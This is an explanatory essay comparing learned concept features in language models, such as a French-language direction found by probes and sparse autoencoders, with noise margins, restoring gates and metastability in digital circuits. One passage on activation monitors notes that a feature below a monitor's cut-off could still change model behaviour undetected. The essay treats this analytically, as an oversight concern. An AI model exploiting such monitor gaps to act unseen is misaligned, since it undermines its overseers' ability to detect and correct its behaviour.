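# Learned Discrete Concepts Near Their Boundaries, Compared with Noise Margins and Metastability in Digital Logic

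## Bits in a circuit and features in a neural network

Digital logic computes with voltages, which can take any value in a range. Engineers treat one range of voltages as 0 and a separate, higher range as 1, a practice called the digital abstraction. Neural networks also compute with continuous quantities, and researchers have repeatedly found quantities in trained networks that behave somewhat like categories, such as a number that is high when a text is in French and close to zero when it isn't. Nobody chose those levels or put any space between them. The resemblance matters most at boundary cases, inputs near the line between two categories, because that is where a circuit's reliability depends on deliberate engineering.

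### A bit is a range of voltages

In typical digital hardware, according to the University of Washington's course slides *What is digital hardware?*, a voltage between 0 and 0.8 volts counts as 0, and a voltage between 2.0 and 5 volts counts as 1. Signals at 0.3 and 0.6 volts therefore both count as 0, despite their different voltages. Between 0.8 and 2.0 volts lies the forbidden zone, where behaviour is not guaranteed. The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Digital Abstraction* (2017) show why these ranges are needed, using a chain of blocks that copy or invert a picture, with brightness encoded directly as voltage. Every block adds a small error. Because the slightly wrong voltage is also valid for a slightly different picture, no later block can detect the error, and errors accumulate along the chain. Two agreed ranges fix this, provided that every gate turns valid inputs into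 valid outputs (the static discipline) and leaves some room for noise. The reliability comes from engineering and owes little to the physics. According to the University of Washington's *Paradigms underlying digital computation*, logic voltages are huge compared with the noise, and circuits restore them at every step.

### Inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a probability for every token that might come next. It first turns each token into a list of numbers. In Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, that list has 2,048 entries and passes through 16 layers. The numbers a network computes internally for a given input are its activations. One can picture such a list as a point, or an arrow from the origin, in a space of 2,048 dimensions, but this picture is of limited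 help. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) call the raw numbers opaque to a human reader.

The central object is the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every layer reads and adds to. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, describe it as the communication channel between layers. Each layer has two kinds of block. Attention blocks move information between positions. Take the word "chat", which means a conversation in English and a cat in French: attention is how the vector at "chat" comes to reflect the language of the words before it. MLP blocks (for "multi-layer perceptron") work on each position separately. An MLP block multiplies the vector by a matrix of learned weights, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear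 function that mostly suppresses negative values, and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original size. Leaving attention aside, the update is

h_new = h + W_out · σ(W_in · γ(h) + b_in) + b_out

where h is the residual stream, γ rescales it, σ is the nonlinear function, and the W's and b's are numbers fixed in training. The individual outputs of σ are the network's neurons.

After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final vector into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The simplest rule is to pick the token with the highest logit. Many systems instead draw a token at random, giving higher-scoring tokens better odds. Both methods output a single token, and in a standard transformer this is the first step that has to be discrete. Under the simplest rule, the output is the same whether the top token wins by 10.01 to 10.00 or by 15 to 5.

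(The network does run on digital chips, so each activation is itself a string of bits, and the hardware protects those bits very well. But the protection covers the arithmetic only. A chip will add 0.4999 and 0.0002 correctly whether or not the sum carries some learned concept across a line.)

### Finding "this text is in French"

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no settled definition of "feature", and use the word to mean a property of the input that most people would recognise. "This text is in French" is a feature under any of the definitions in use. The working hypothesis, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) lay out at length in *Toy Models of Superposition*, is that networks represent such properties as directions in activation space. A feature direction for French would be a vector d such that moving the activation along d represents more French. The activation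 is then the sum of the directions of all the features present, each multiplied by its strength, and the strength of the French feature is a single number that represents how French the text is.

*Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) shows one way to get that number, for English against Chinese and English against Spanish. Srivastav recorded a model's activations on 20,000 pairs of translated sentences, found the directions along which the activations varied most, and kept the direction that best separated the two languages. The language coordinate of any activation h is z = (h − μ) · d, where μ is the average activation and d is the chosen direction, scaled to length one.

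A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a concept from a model's activations. Gurnee and colleagues built one for French using Europarl, the multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament. They averaged the neuron activations over each passage, labelled the passages by language, and trained a classifier that compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold. They also restricted the probe to very few neurons, in the extreme case to one, and found single neurons that are active on French text and nearly silent elsewhere. Fixing one such neuron at zero raised the model's prediction error on French by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters, and barely affected other languages. In a model a hundred times larger, the same operation raised the error by 0.2%, so that model evidently doesn't depend on any one neuron for its French. Even the good French neuron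 responded to French names in text that wasn't French, so its boundary was fuzzy.

A neuron that represents a single concept seems to be the exception. Models have far more concepts to represent than they have dimensions. In superposition, a model represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. A plane has room for only two directions at right angles, but a space of thousands of dimensions has room for a vast number that are almost at right angles. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was rare, it stored extra features in overlapping directions, which caused some interference between them. Gurnee and colleagues saw something similar in a real language model, where three neurons each responded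 to "social security" and to unrelated phrases, but the sum of the three picked out "social security" almost perfectly. The evidence that large models rely on superposition is indirect, as *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) points out, and consists mostly of the success of one tool.

That tool is the sparse autoencoder, a separate small network that learns to split activations into many features, few of them active at once. Its encoder turns an activation into a much longer list of feature strengths f₁, f₂ and so on. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation as

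h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where each d is a feature direction and b is a constant. Training typically penalises the reconstruction error together with the total of the strengths, which pushes most strengths to zero. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's production models. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which could leave up to about a third unexplained.

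An autoencoder learns its features without labels, so researchers name each feature afterwards from the text on which it is active. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025) searched about two million features from Llama 3.2 1B and found 540 that were specific to one of 15 languages, French among them. Counting which of the 540 were active on a passage identified its language about as well as fastText, a standard language-identification program.

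### Why a continuous number looks like a switch

A feature that is zero on nearly all text and positive on French text looks like a bit, partly because of how it is measured. The autoencoders that Andrylie and colleagues used on Llama keep the 32 largest feature strengths on each token and set the rest to exactly zero. If the French feature ranks 33rd, it is recorded as zero, even though the model's own activation vector, which has no such cutoff, may have a sizable component along the French direction.

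Ordinary text can also make a network's features look more cleanly separated than they are. *Language steering in latent space to mitigate unintended code-switching* (2025) reports that sentences in different languages form tight clusters in the final layer of two small models. It also reports that a classifier using only one dimension tells two languages apart with an accuracy of 0.96 to 1.00 (English and Spanish did worse than the more distant pairs). But each test sentence was in a single language, so the clusters would look well separated even if the network put mixed-language text between them.

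A continuous change to a model's activations can seem like flipping a switch in its output. In *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering* (2025), raising the strength of one autoencoder feature turned a model's output into French, Spanish, Chinese or Japanese in up to 90% of cases. Srivastav pushed activations along the English–Chinese axis in Qwen 3.5-2B, another small model, and raised the share of Chinese characters in its answers to English prompts from zero to 99%, compared with 3% for a random push of the same size. At least part of this abruptness must come from the last step, where the model has to produce one token or another. Once it produces a Chinese token, that token also becomes part of the text it continues.

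Feature activations are graded, and a weak activation can mean something quite different from a strong one. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, examined a feature for Arabic script in a one-layer transformer. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. That share was only 25% when the feature was barely active, and 98% when its strength was above 5.

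*Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a similar gradation for French. In sentences that end in a noun from a different language, the French feature was weaker on a French noun after foreign words than on the same noun alone. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) tracks a Chinese-language feature in five models that sometimes switch to Chinese unprompted, and finds that its value rises gradually over the tokens before the switch and peaks at the switch. Both results are averages, however, and an average can change gradually even when every individual case changes abruptly. The results suggest, but don't establish, that individual activations took intermediate values.

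A more direct test is to remove the intermediate values. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders and closely related networks whose features could only be 0 or 1. Reconstruction got worse, and so did the language model's predictions when the reconstructed activations replaced the originals, so treating these features as bits loses information that the model uses. Some of the binary features were active on more than half of all tokens and had no recognisable meaning. Quirke and colleagues suspect that the information once held in low activation strengths had moved into these features.

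### Four questions

A circuit designer looking at the French feature would want to know four things about it.

A logic circuit has a gap between off and on because its designers kept settled signals out of the forbidden zone. The French coordinate might have a similar gap, with its values bunched around a low and a high value and few in between. Or its values might spread over the whole range, in which case "on" would only mean above a cut-off that somebody picked.

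In a digital circuit, later gates restore a disturbed signal. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim study a possibly related phenomenon in language models, activation plateaus, which are regions of activation space where small changes barely alter the output. A plateau could mean either that later layers actively pull an activation back or only that they are insensitive to its exact position.

According to MIT OpenCourseWare, reading a voltage takes longer the closer it lies to the threshold, and a storage circuit can stay between 0 and 1 for arbitrarily long, a condition known as metastability. A standard transformer, by contrast, can't take longer over a hard token. An ambiguous "chat" passes through the same 16 layers as a clear one before the model outputs the next token.

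Different readers of the same signal can disagree, where a reader is anything that acts on a signal or an activation, such as a gate, a later layer or a monitor. Two gates may treat the same forbidden-zone voltage as different bits without either being faulty. In a network the disagreement can be greater, because a probe may find a concept in a place where the model's output doesn't depend on it. When Srivastav erased the language coordinate in the early and middle layers of Qwen 3.5-2B, answers to Chinese prompts stayed 89% Chinese, but erasing it at the last layer reduced that to 18%. Either the model wasn't relying on that coordinate in the earlier layers, or later layers rebuilt it from something else.

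Whether a monitor and the model's own later layers detect a feature at the same strength has become a practical concern. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a shift at Anthropic towards monitors that inspect activations directly, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. If the later layers respond at a lower strength than the monitor's cut-off, an activation between the two levels can change what the model does without being detected by the monitor.

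## Noise margins and gates that restore the signal

Circuit designers keep gates from reading the same voltage as different bits by making every gate in a system use the same voltage levels, with stricter levels for sending a bit than for receiving one. The MIT OpenCourseWare course presents this scheme after two others that fail, and the reasons they fail explain most of its design.

### Three attempts at a rule

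A single threshold gives every voltage a meaning, but gates can read voltages near it differently because no two are manufactured exactly alike. Suppose anything below 1.4 V is meant to be a 0 and anything else a 1. One gate might switch at 1.38 V and its neighbour at 1.42 V, so the first would read 1.40 V as a 1 and the second would read it as a 0. Making them agree on that one bit would take expensive precision components and tight temperature control.

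The second attempt uses two thresholds, such as 0.8 V and 2.0 V, with a forbidden zone between them. A gate can switch anywhere in the zone and still read every valid input correctly, so its internal reference voltage can come from cheap resistors accurate to 10% and can drift as the chip warms up. Inside the zone, a gate needn't be consistent. It may treat 1.4 V as a 0 now and as a 1 a moment later, or output a voltage that is neither.

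This rule fails when there is noise on a wire. Suppose a gate outputs 0.79 V, a legal 0, and the wire picks up 20 millivolts (mV) of noise. The next gate receives 0.81 V, which is in the forbidden zone, so the bit may be lost even though both gates met the rule.

The third attempt therefore holds outputs to a tighter standard than inputs, a requirement MIT OpenCourseWare also gives in a worked example. This takes four voltage levels. The definitions below follow MIT's *Recap*, and the values are those Texas Instruments (1983) gives for the SN7400, a classic transistor–transistor logic (TTL) chip.

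| Level | Meaning | SN7400 |
|---|---|---|
| VOL | highest voltage a gate may output as a 0 | 0.4 V |
| VIL | highest voltage a gate must read as a 0 | 0.8 V |
| VIH | lowest voltage a gate must read as a 1 | 2.0 V |
| VOH | lowest voltage a gate may output as a 1 | 2.4 V |

The noise margins are the gaps between what one gate may send and what the next must accept:

low margin = VIL − VOL = 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 V

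high margin = VOH − VIH = 2.4 − 2.0 = 0.4 V

The two margins can differ. In the SN74LS00, a later low-power version of the same chip, they are 0.3 V and 0.5 V at full load, and a designer has to plan around the smaller one.

Texas Instruments guarantees the SN7400's output voltages under worst-case conditions. The chip contains NAND gates, whose output is 0 only when both inputs are 1. The datasheet specifies the low output with the input at 2.0 V, the weakest valid 1, and the high output with the input at 0.8 V, the weakest valid 0. Both figures assume the lowest permitted supply voltage and a stated load current. Dividing that load current by the current one input draws gives a limit of ten inputs per output. Typical outputs are much better, at 0.2 V and 3.4 V, but designers can't rely on them because they aren't guaranteed.

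### Why the gain has to change

The four levels put a condition on the gate's transfer curve, the graph of its output voltage against its input voltage. Join the two inputs of a NAND gate and it becomes an inverter. At an input of 0.8 V it must output at least 2.4 V, and at 2.0 V it must output at most 0.4 V. A rise of 1.2 V at the input therefore has to produce a fall of at least 2.0 V at the output. Ignoring the minus sign, the average gain across the forbidden zone is at least 2.0/1.2, or about 1.67. The general form is

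(VOH − VOL) / (VIH − VIL) = 1 + (low margin + high margin) / (VIH − VIL)

and the right-hand side exceeds 1 whenever the margins are positive. A device whose gain never exceeds 1 can't have noise margins at all, whatever levels one picks.

The gain also can't be high everywhere, because outputs serve as inputs to other gates and both have to fit in the same 0 to 5 V range. For example, in a TTL buffer, a gate that outputs the bit it receives, inputs from 0 to 0.8 V must all give outputs from 0 to 0.4 V, so the average gain over that range is at most 0.5. Inputs from 2.0 to 5 V must give outputs from 2.4 to 5 V, so the average gain there is at most 0.87. The curve therefore has to be fairly flat around each valid level and steep in between.

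That rules out building gates from resistors alone, because a resistor network has the same gain at every voltage. A gain of 0.2 would shrink an error of 100 mV to 20 mV, but it would also shrink a 2 V difference between 0 and 1 to 0.4 V.

The same problem occurs outside electronics. *Scalable, Time-Responsive, Digital, Energy-Efficient Molecular Circuits using DNA Strand Displacement* (2010) describes logic gates made of DNA, in which a bit is a mixture of "1" molecules and "0" molecules. The basic gates respond in proportion to their inputs, so at best they preserve a signal, and in practice each one degrades it slightly. The design therefore includes a separate restoration gate, which in its idealised form squares the ratio of "1" to "0" molecules. A signal that is 90% correct enters with a ratio of 9 to 1 and leaves with a ratio of 81 to 1, which is nearly 99% correct.

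One standard choice is to set the input limits, VIL and VIH, at the points on the curve where the slope is −1, as *Estimation methods for static noise margins in CMOS subthreshold logic circuits* does for inverters. The gate shrinks a small input error when the input is below VIL or above VIH, and enlarges it when the input is between them.

But the curve doesn't determine the levels. A problem set from MIT OpenCourseWare describes an inverter whose output falls from 4 V to 1 V as its input rises from 1 V to 2.5 V, and reaches its minimum of 0.5 V at an input of 3 V. One legal set of levels is 0.5, 1, 3.5 and 4 V (in the order of the table), and another is 1, 1.5, 2.5 and 3 V. Both give margins of 0.5 V. An input of 3.2 V is in the forbidden zone under the first convention and a valid 1 under the second, so gates with identical curves still need a shared convention. Nobody agreed on a convention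 for the French coordinate of a language model. If that coordinate has anything like a forbidden zone, training produced it, and researchers have to find it by measurement.

### Errors along a chain

The chain of picture-copying blocks described earlier failed because its errors added up. Suppose that each stage adds 10 mV of error, always in the same direction, and multiplies the error it receives by its gain g:

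new error = g × old error + 10 mV

A copying stage has g = 1, so the error after 100 stages is 1,000 mV, or a full volt. (If the errors had random signs they would partly cancel, and the typical total would be nearer 100 mV. It would still keep growing with the length of the chain.)

If each stage adds 10 mV of error and each restoring gate has a gain of 0.2 near the valid level, the error after successive stages is 10, 12, 12.4 and 12.48 mV. It settles at 10/(1 − 0.2) = 12.5 mV and stays there however many stages follow. A single larger disturbance shrinks toward the same level. An error of 200 mV becomes 50 mV after one stage, then 20, 14 and 12.8 mV. A perfect input comes out slightly worse, but this is harmless as long as the steady error is well inside the noise margin.

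The steep part of the curve helps indirectly because, with the total swing fixed, a steeper middle leaves flatter ends. *From materials to systems* (2017) found that in simulated chains of inverters built from tiny magnets, devices with higher gain deviated less and recovered noisy signals better.

The calculation holds only while the signal stays on the flat part. If a disturbance pushes it far enough up the steep part, the next gates enlarge the error until the signal reaches the opposite level. Later gates then restore the wrong bit as effectively as they would have restored the right one, so the error can't be detected from the voltage.

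### Why small parts add up to large systems

An engineer can check each restoring gate separately, whereas the quality of an output in the picture chain depended on how many blocks came before it. The full static discipline in the MIT course requires a gate to read its inputs by the agreed input levels and keep its outputs within the agreed output levels. The gate's maker must also supply a table of the output for every combination of input bits, and a maximum delay between the inputs becoming valid and the output becoming valid. For the SN7400, that delay is 22 nanoseconds under the test conditions.

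The wiring rules require that every part obey the discipline, that every input come from exactly one source, and that no path lead from a gate's output back to its own input. Any system that follows these rules also obeys the discipline. The proof starts with a gate whose inputs all come from outside the system. Those inputs are valid, so the gate's output is valid, and its table gives the bit. All the inputs of some other gate are then known, and the same step can be repeated until no gates remain. The system's delay is the sum of the delays along its slowest path. The finished system can then be used as a part of a larger one, and the argument holds for systems of any size.

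Researchers cannot make this argument for a trained network, because no specification sets the range in which a layer's French coordinate must lie at its input or output. They therefore learn little about a stack of sixteen layers from checking one.

Under this discipline, a valid output doesn't prove that the input was valid. In another problem, MIT OpenCourseWare points out that if a buffer outputs a clean 0, one can conclude only that its input was below VIH. The input may have been well inside the forbidden zone, so someone who measures only the output can't tell a solid 0 at the input from a borderline voltage that happened to produce a 0.

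### An endless chain and a loop of two

The margins so far came from choosing levels and subtracting. We can also calculate the most noise a particular gate could withstand in a chain of any length. For the inverter in the MIT problem set, we follow a signal through two inverters in a row, with worst-case noise of size N on each wire.

A 0 starts at 0.5 V, the lowest voltage the inverter can produce. Noise raises it to 0.5 + N. The first inverter outputs 5 − 2N, and noise lowers that to 5 − 3N. The second inverter outputs 0.5 V again only if it receives at least 3 V, so N can be at most 2/3 V. At that limit the signal still leaves the pair at 0.5 V, so it would pass through any number of further pairs without degrading.

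Slightly more noise can turn a 0 into a 1 over four pairs. If N is 0.7 V and the curve is straight between the points given above, the signal leaves successive pairs at 0.6, 0.8, 1.4 and 3.8 V. The early steps are small, so a test on a single pair might well have missed the problem.

The wiring rules above exclude loops, but circuits store a bit by connecting the output of the second inverter back to the input of the first. One inverter's low output keeps the other's output high, and that high output keeps the first one low. With the same noise on each trip around the loop, the voltages on successive trips are again 0.6, 0.8, 1.4 and 3.8, and the stored 0 becomes a 1.

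Lohstroh, Seevinck and De Groot (1983), in *Worst-case static noise margin criteria for logic circuits and their mathematical equivalence*, showed that, in general, the worst-case static noise margin of an infinitely long chain of gates equals that of a two-gate loop. An engineer can therefore find how much noise an endless chain withstands by studying a two-gate loop. Some earlier methods had calculated the margin from chains and others from loops.

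They also proved that four criteria for the margin are equivalent. *Analytical Modeling of SRAM Dynamic Stability*, by Zhang, Arapostathis and colleagues, lists several such criteria for SRAM, which stores each bit in a loop of this kind. One criterion places the limit where two of the loop's resting points merge, and another where the gain around the loop reaches 1. A third expresses the same condition through the derivatives of the circuit equations. The best-known criterion uses the butterfly plot, in which one inverter's transfer curve and the mirror image of the other's enclose two wing-shaped areas. The margin is the side of the largest square that fits inside.

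"Worst case" here means a disturbance of the same size on both inverters, in the two directions that do the most harm. *Accurate and Insightful Closed-Form Prediction of Subthreshold SRAM Hold Failure Rate* (Van Brandt, Saeidi and colleagues, 2022) simulated a memory cell at a supply of only 150 mV. A disturbance of 26 mV on both inverters was enough to make the cell fail, while a disturbance on only one had to reach 36 mV.

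### What the guarantee assumes

Restoring the signal depends on noise staying within the margin. A static margin is calculated for constant noise, so it underestimates how large a short pulse can be tolerated. Zhang and colleagues found that a pulse flips a memory cell only if it exceeds the static margin and lasts longer than a critical time. After a shorter pulse, the cell returns to its original state.

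However, a static margin can overstate a circuit's reliability over long periods. Thermal noise, which comes from the random motion of electrons, has no fixed maximum, so a fluctuation large enough to exceed the margin will eventually occur. Van Brandt, Delvenne and Flandre (2024), in *Variability-Aware Noise-Induced Dynamic Instability of Ultra-Low-Voltage SRAM Bitcells*, simulated memory cells running at 200 mV. The cell as designed had a margin of 61 mV, but manufacturing variation left some cells with 5 mV or 1 mV. These cells would still have passed a static test, yet those with 5 mV flipped after about a millisecond on average, and those with 1 mV after a few microseconds.

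Ordinary logic avoids this by running at much higher voltages. In *Dissipation-Reliability Tradeoff for Stochastic CMOS Bits in Series* (Murphy, Nicholson and colleagues, 2026), the logarithm of the average time to a thermal bit flip grew with the square of the supply voltage. If that scaling continues, doubling the voltage raises the time, measured in the circuit's own units, to roughly the fourth power, so a thousand units would become a trillion. Conventional logic runs at 0.7 to 1 V, about 30 or more times the thermal voltage (roughly 26 mV at room temperature). Even at these voltages, correct operation isn't guaranteed, but engineers have made the probability of failure small enough to ignore.

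The guarantee also assumes that the parts behave as specified, and at very low voltages many don't. Transistors vary, and an unbalanced gate can lose its ability to restore. Engineers long supposed that one such gate would ruin a circuit. McCourt, Fiete and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable arithmetic circuits using less reliable (sub-digital) logic*, simulated four kinds of arithmetic circuit and found otherwise. The probability that a circuit fails is approximately

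P(circuit) ≈ ½ · N · P(gate)^k

where N is the number of gates, P(gate) is the probability that one gate fails to restore, and k is the number of failed gates that must cluster together to produce a wrong answer. At about 3.25 times the thermal voltage, k is around 8. If one gate in a hundred fails to restore, a circuit of 1,000 gates then fails with a probability of about 5 in 100 trillion.

The slope of the transfer curve explains this. At ordinary voltages the curve is steep, and a badly unbalanced gate sticks at 0 or 1 whatever its input. At very low voltages the curve is gentle, so a failed gate weakens the signal only slightly, and a working gate later in the circuit can restore it. These simulations cover settled voltages and leave out thermal noise and timing errors, so they don't yet establish that a whole chip would work. But they show that a reliable circuit can contain gates that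 don't restore the signal. Similarly, finding one layer of a neural network that fails to restore a feature wouldn't settle whether the whole network restores it.

Finally, the composition argument assumes valid inputs. Even in a well-designed circuit, every change from 0 to 1 passes through the forbidden zone, so the static discipline guarantees a valid output only after the stated delay. Designers can make the rest of the circuit wait that long, but they can't control when someone presses a button or when a signal changes in a machine with its own clock. Either input may change just as the circuit reads it. A storage loop that reads the signal partway through a change can become metastable, and the static discipline doesn't prevent this because its guarantee covers only valid inputs.

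## Metastability and the time a decision takes

According to *Small Hazard-free Transducers* (2018), hardware developers in the late 1970s were still arguing over whether a well-designed circuit could rule out metastability. Marino settled the question in 1981 with a topological proof that no circuit can avoid metastability in general. Lamport (2012) makes a similar argument in *Buridan's Principle*, using almost no electronics.

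### Why no device can always decide in time

The name comes from an old puzzle about a donkey that stands exactly between two bales of hay and starves because it has no reason to prefer either. Lamport puts the bales at positions 0 and 1 and lets the donkey start at some point x between them. A_t(x) is the donkey's position t seconds later. The argument has two premises:

- A donkey that starts at a bale stays there, so A_t(0) = 0 and A_t(1) = 1 for every t.
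- The donkey is a physical system, so A_t(x) is a continuous function of x. A small enough change in the starting point makes only a small change in where the donkey is at time t.

A continuous function that equals 0 at one end and 1 at the other takes every value in between, so from some starting point the donkey is at 0.5 after t seconds. By continuity, there is a whole interval of starting points around that one from which it hasn't yet reached either bale. This is true for any t, including one long enough for the donkey to starve. Lamport's general principle is that no device can guarantee a discrete decision within a fixed time if its input varies continuously.

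A flip-flop is a storage circuit that reads its input at each tick of a clock. Here x is the time, relative to the tick, when the input rises from 0 to 1. The flip-flop stores a 1 if the input rises well before the tick and a 0 if it rises well after. The stored voltage a nanosecond later is a continuous function of x, so for some values of x it is still halfway between the voltages for 0 and 1.

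A default action, the usual proposal, doesn't avoid this problem, because deciding when to use it depends on the same continuous quantities. A driver at a railway crossing who stops whenever it's unclear whether there is time to cross still has to decide whether the case is unclear enough to stop for. The proof doesn't depend on how the donkey chooses, so adding a rule gives a different function A_t that is still continuous. A circuit that detects metastability has the same problem. It has to sort a continuous voltage into "metastable" or "settled", and can become metastable while doing so, as *Metastability*, a draft chapter on hardware design, points out. Lamport's notes on *Buridan's Principle* mention a related proposal from 2008, to settle very close elections by a coin toss and so avoid disputes over the count. The losing side could still dispute whether the count was close enough for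 a toss.

Noise, the other commonly proposed solution, changes which starting points delay the decision but doesn't eliminate them. Nobody can balance a ball on a knife edge, because tiny vibrations knock it off, and Lamport accepts that noise likewise makes it impossible to starve the donkey on purpose. But if the ball lands near the edge by chance, a vibration is as likely to hold it there as to push it off. In classical physics, random vibrations are also just physical causes we don't know, and the outcome still varies continuously with the starting point.

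Continuity is the premise to challenge in Lamport's argument. It follows from known theorems for systems governed by ordinary differential equations, under reasonable conditions, but Lamport acknowledges that for quantum measurements he has only an example and no general proof. An electron's spin always comes out as up or down, so a device that reads a bit from it seems to decide at once. However, reading the spin within a fixed time means confining the electron to a limited region, and by the uncertainty principle the electron then has some chance of moving so fast that it passes between the two detectors.

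One can still give up either the fixed time limit or the discrete choice. A driver heading for a tree in the middle of the road might hit it while choosing a side. A driver who can stop gives up the time limit and never hits the tree, but may wait in front of it for a while before choosing. Someone torn between chocolate and vanilla can give up the discrete choice and have half of each.

Lamport concedes that no experiment could show that a decision takes unbounded time. In practice, the prediction is that some decisions will take far longer than usual. He describes test circuits that search for bad inputs and can make a device that normally decides within a microsecond hang for milliseconds. Engineers were slow to believe that the problem existed. Lamport's notes repeat a story from Charles Molnar, an early researcher on the problem, about a reviewer who rejected a paper on the grounds that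 he was an expert and would have heard of the problem if it were real.

Most of a computer's decisions avoid metastability because their inputs are already valid bits. This includes the comparison of two logits at the end of a transformer. When the logits are nearly tied, a small change in either one can change which token is chosen, but the near-tie doesn't delay the choice.

### How a latch leaves the middle

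The storage loop described earlier, two inverters each feeding the other, is the core of a latch, and a typical flip-flop contains two latches. Ginosar (2011), in *Metastability and Synchronizers*, analyses what happens when both inverters sit near the middle of their range. There each one acts as an amplifier with gain −A, and it drives the other's input, which has capacitance C, through a resistance R. With voltages measured from the midpoint,

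RC · dV_A/dt = −A·V_B − V_A

RC · dV_B/dt = −A·V_A − V_B

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives an equation for the difference V = V_A − V_B alone:

dV/dt = V/τ, where τ = RC/(A − 1)

so that

V = V₀ · exp(t/τ)

where V₀ is the difference at the moment the latch closes. The growth requires A to be greater than 1. If A were less than 1, any difference would die away and the loop couldn't hold a bit. The steep middle of the transfer curve, which noise margins also require, is therefore what makes the balance point unstable. A higher gain shortens τ and a heavier electrical load lengthens it.

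The exponential growth ends at about V₁ = 0.1 V, roughly the threshold voltage of a transistor, and from there the latch behaves like ordinary logic. Setting V equal to V₁ gives the time to leave metastability:

t = τ · ln(V₁/V₀)

Suppose the latch starts 1 microvolt from balance and τ is 10 picoseconds (ps). The ratio V₁/V₀ is 100,000, its natural logarithm is 11.5, and the latch takes about 115 ps. Every tenfold reduction in V₀ adds 23 ps, so a start of 10 picovolts, the smallest that Ginosar simulated, takes about 230 ps, and a latch that started exactly at balance would never settle.

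The voltage difference grows in a straight line from the start on a logarithmic plot, but on an ordinary plot the latch appears stuck for most of this time and then suddenly moves. The draft chapter shows the same effect with a simulated ball released a ten-trillionth of a metre from the top of a hill. At the scale of metres, the ball seems to rest for about ten seconds before it rolls down, but a magnified view shows it moving away well before that.

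Ginosar warns against taking the case of exactly zero too seriously. Thermal noise is between a microvolt and a millivolt, much larger than the smallest starting voltages in his simulations. Since nobody knows V₀ for a particular event, engineers calculate the probability that a latch is still metastable when something reads it.

### Calculating the failure rate

The latch can become metastable when its input changes within a short window, of width T_W, around the clock tick. The clock ticks F_C times a second, and the input changes F_D times a second at moments unrelated to the clock. Each change falls in a window with probability T_W·F_C, so the latch becomes metastable T_W·F_C·F_D times a second. With a 20 ps window, a 1 GHz clock and an input that changes 100 million times a second, the latch becomes metastable two million times a second.

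Nearly all of these events are harmless because the latch settles before anything reads it. To find the fraction that are still unsettled after a time S, the draft chapter treats the changing input as a straight voltage ramp. Input changes that are evenly spread over the window then give starting voltages that are evenly spread between −V₁ and V₁. After a time S, the latch is still undecided only if it started within V₁·exp(−S/τ) of balance, which is a fraction exp(−S/τ) of the whole range. Multiplying by the rate of entry gives the failure rate, and its inverse is the mean time between failures (MTBF):

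MTBF = exp(S/τ) / (T_W · F_C · F_D)

*Practical Timing Closure in FPGA and ASIC Designs* (2025) gives the same formula for current practice. In the example above, suppose τ is 10 ps and the latch gets a full clock cycle of 1,000 ps to settle. The numerator is then exp(100), or about 2.7 × 10⁴³. Even though the latch enters metastability two million times a second, the MTBF is about 4 × 10²⁹ years.

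That margin depends almost entirely on the ratio S/τ. At low voltage and high temperature, τ might be 100 ps and the window 200 ps. S/τ then drops from 100 to 10, and the circuit fails about every two minutes even if the input changes only a thousand times a second. To prevent this, engineers add flip-flops in a row, each of which allows roughly one more clock cycle for settling.

| Flip-flops in a row | Settling time | Mean time between failures |
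|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 ns | 110 seconds |
| 3 | 2 ns | 28 days |
| 4 | 3 ns | 1,700 years |

Ginosar rounds these to about a minute, a month and 1,000 years. Each extra flip-flop multiplies the MTBF by exp(10), or about 22,000, and delays the signal by one more cycle. In a transformer, the fixed stack of layers might serve as settling time.

If each circuit has an MTBF of 1,700 years, a system with a thousand of them would fail about every 20 months. If τ were 120 ps instead of 100 ps, the MTBF of a single circuit would fall to about 11 years. Beer, Cox and colleagues report in *Variability of Multistage Synchronizers* that neighbouring transistors can vary by more than 50% in chips with features of 40 nanometres or less. For safety-critical products, they add up the failure rates of every unit in a production run. With an MTBF of 1,700 years, a million chips with one circuit each would produce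 nearly 600 failures a year.

The simple formula is also rough for long chains. In one simulated chain of four flip-flops, Beer and colleagues' own formula underestimated the MTBF by a factor of about two, while earlier formulas gave values a hundred to a hundred thousand times lower still. Many earlier formulas treated the delay through each gate as lost settling time, although the gates also amplify the signal and help it settle.

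The exponential has good experimental support. The draft chapter describes the usual measurement, in which one flip-flop samples the output after an adjustable delay and another samples it much later. If the two samples differ, the output hadn't settled when the first was taken. Engineers plot the logarithm of the MTBF against the delay, get a straight line, and read τ from its slope.

The formula assumes that input changes are unrelated to the clock, and this assumption matters more than these corrections. Two clocks derived from the same source can repeat the same few relative timings forever, so that an input either always misses the dangerous window or keeps hitting it. The formula also fails if someone deliberately chooses the timing, as in Lamport's test circuits.

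### What a synchronizer promises

A row of flip-flops used like this is a synchronizer, and the simplest kind has two. The first may become metastable, but it has almost certainly settled by the time the second reads it one cycle later. Ginosar works through the possible outcomes when an input rises just as the clock ticks. In all of them, the second flip-flop outputs a clean signal that goes high one or two cycles after the input does.

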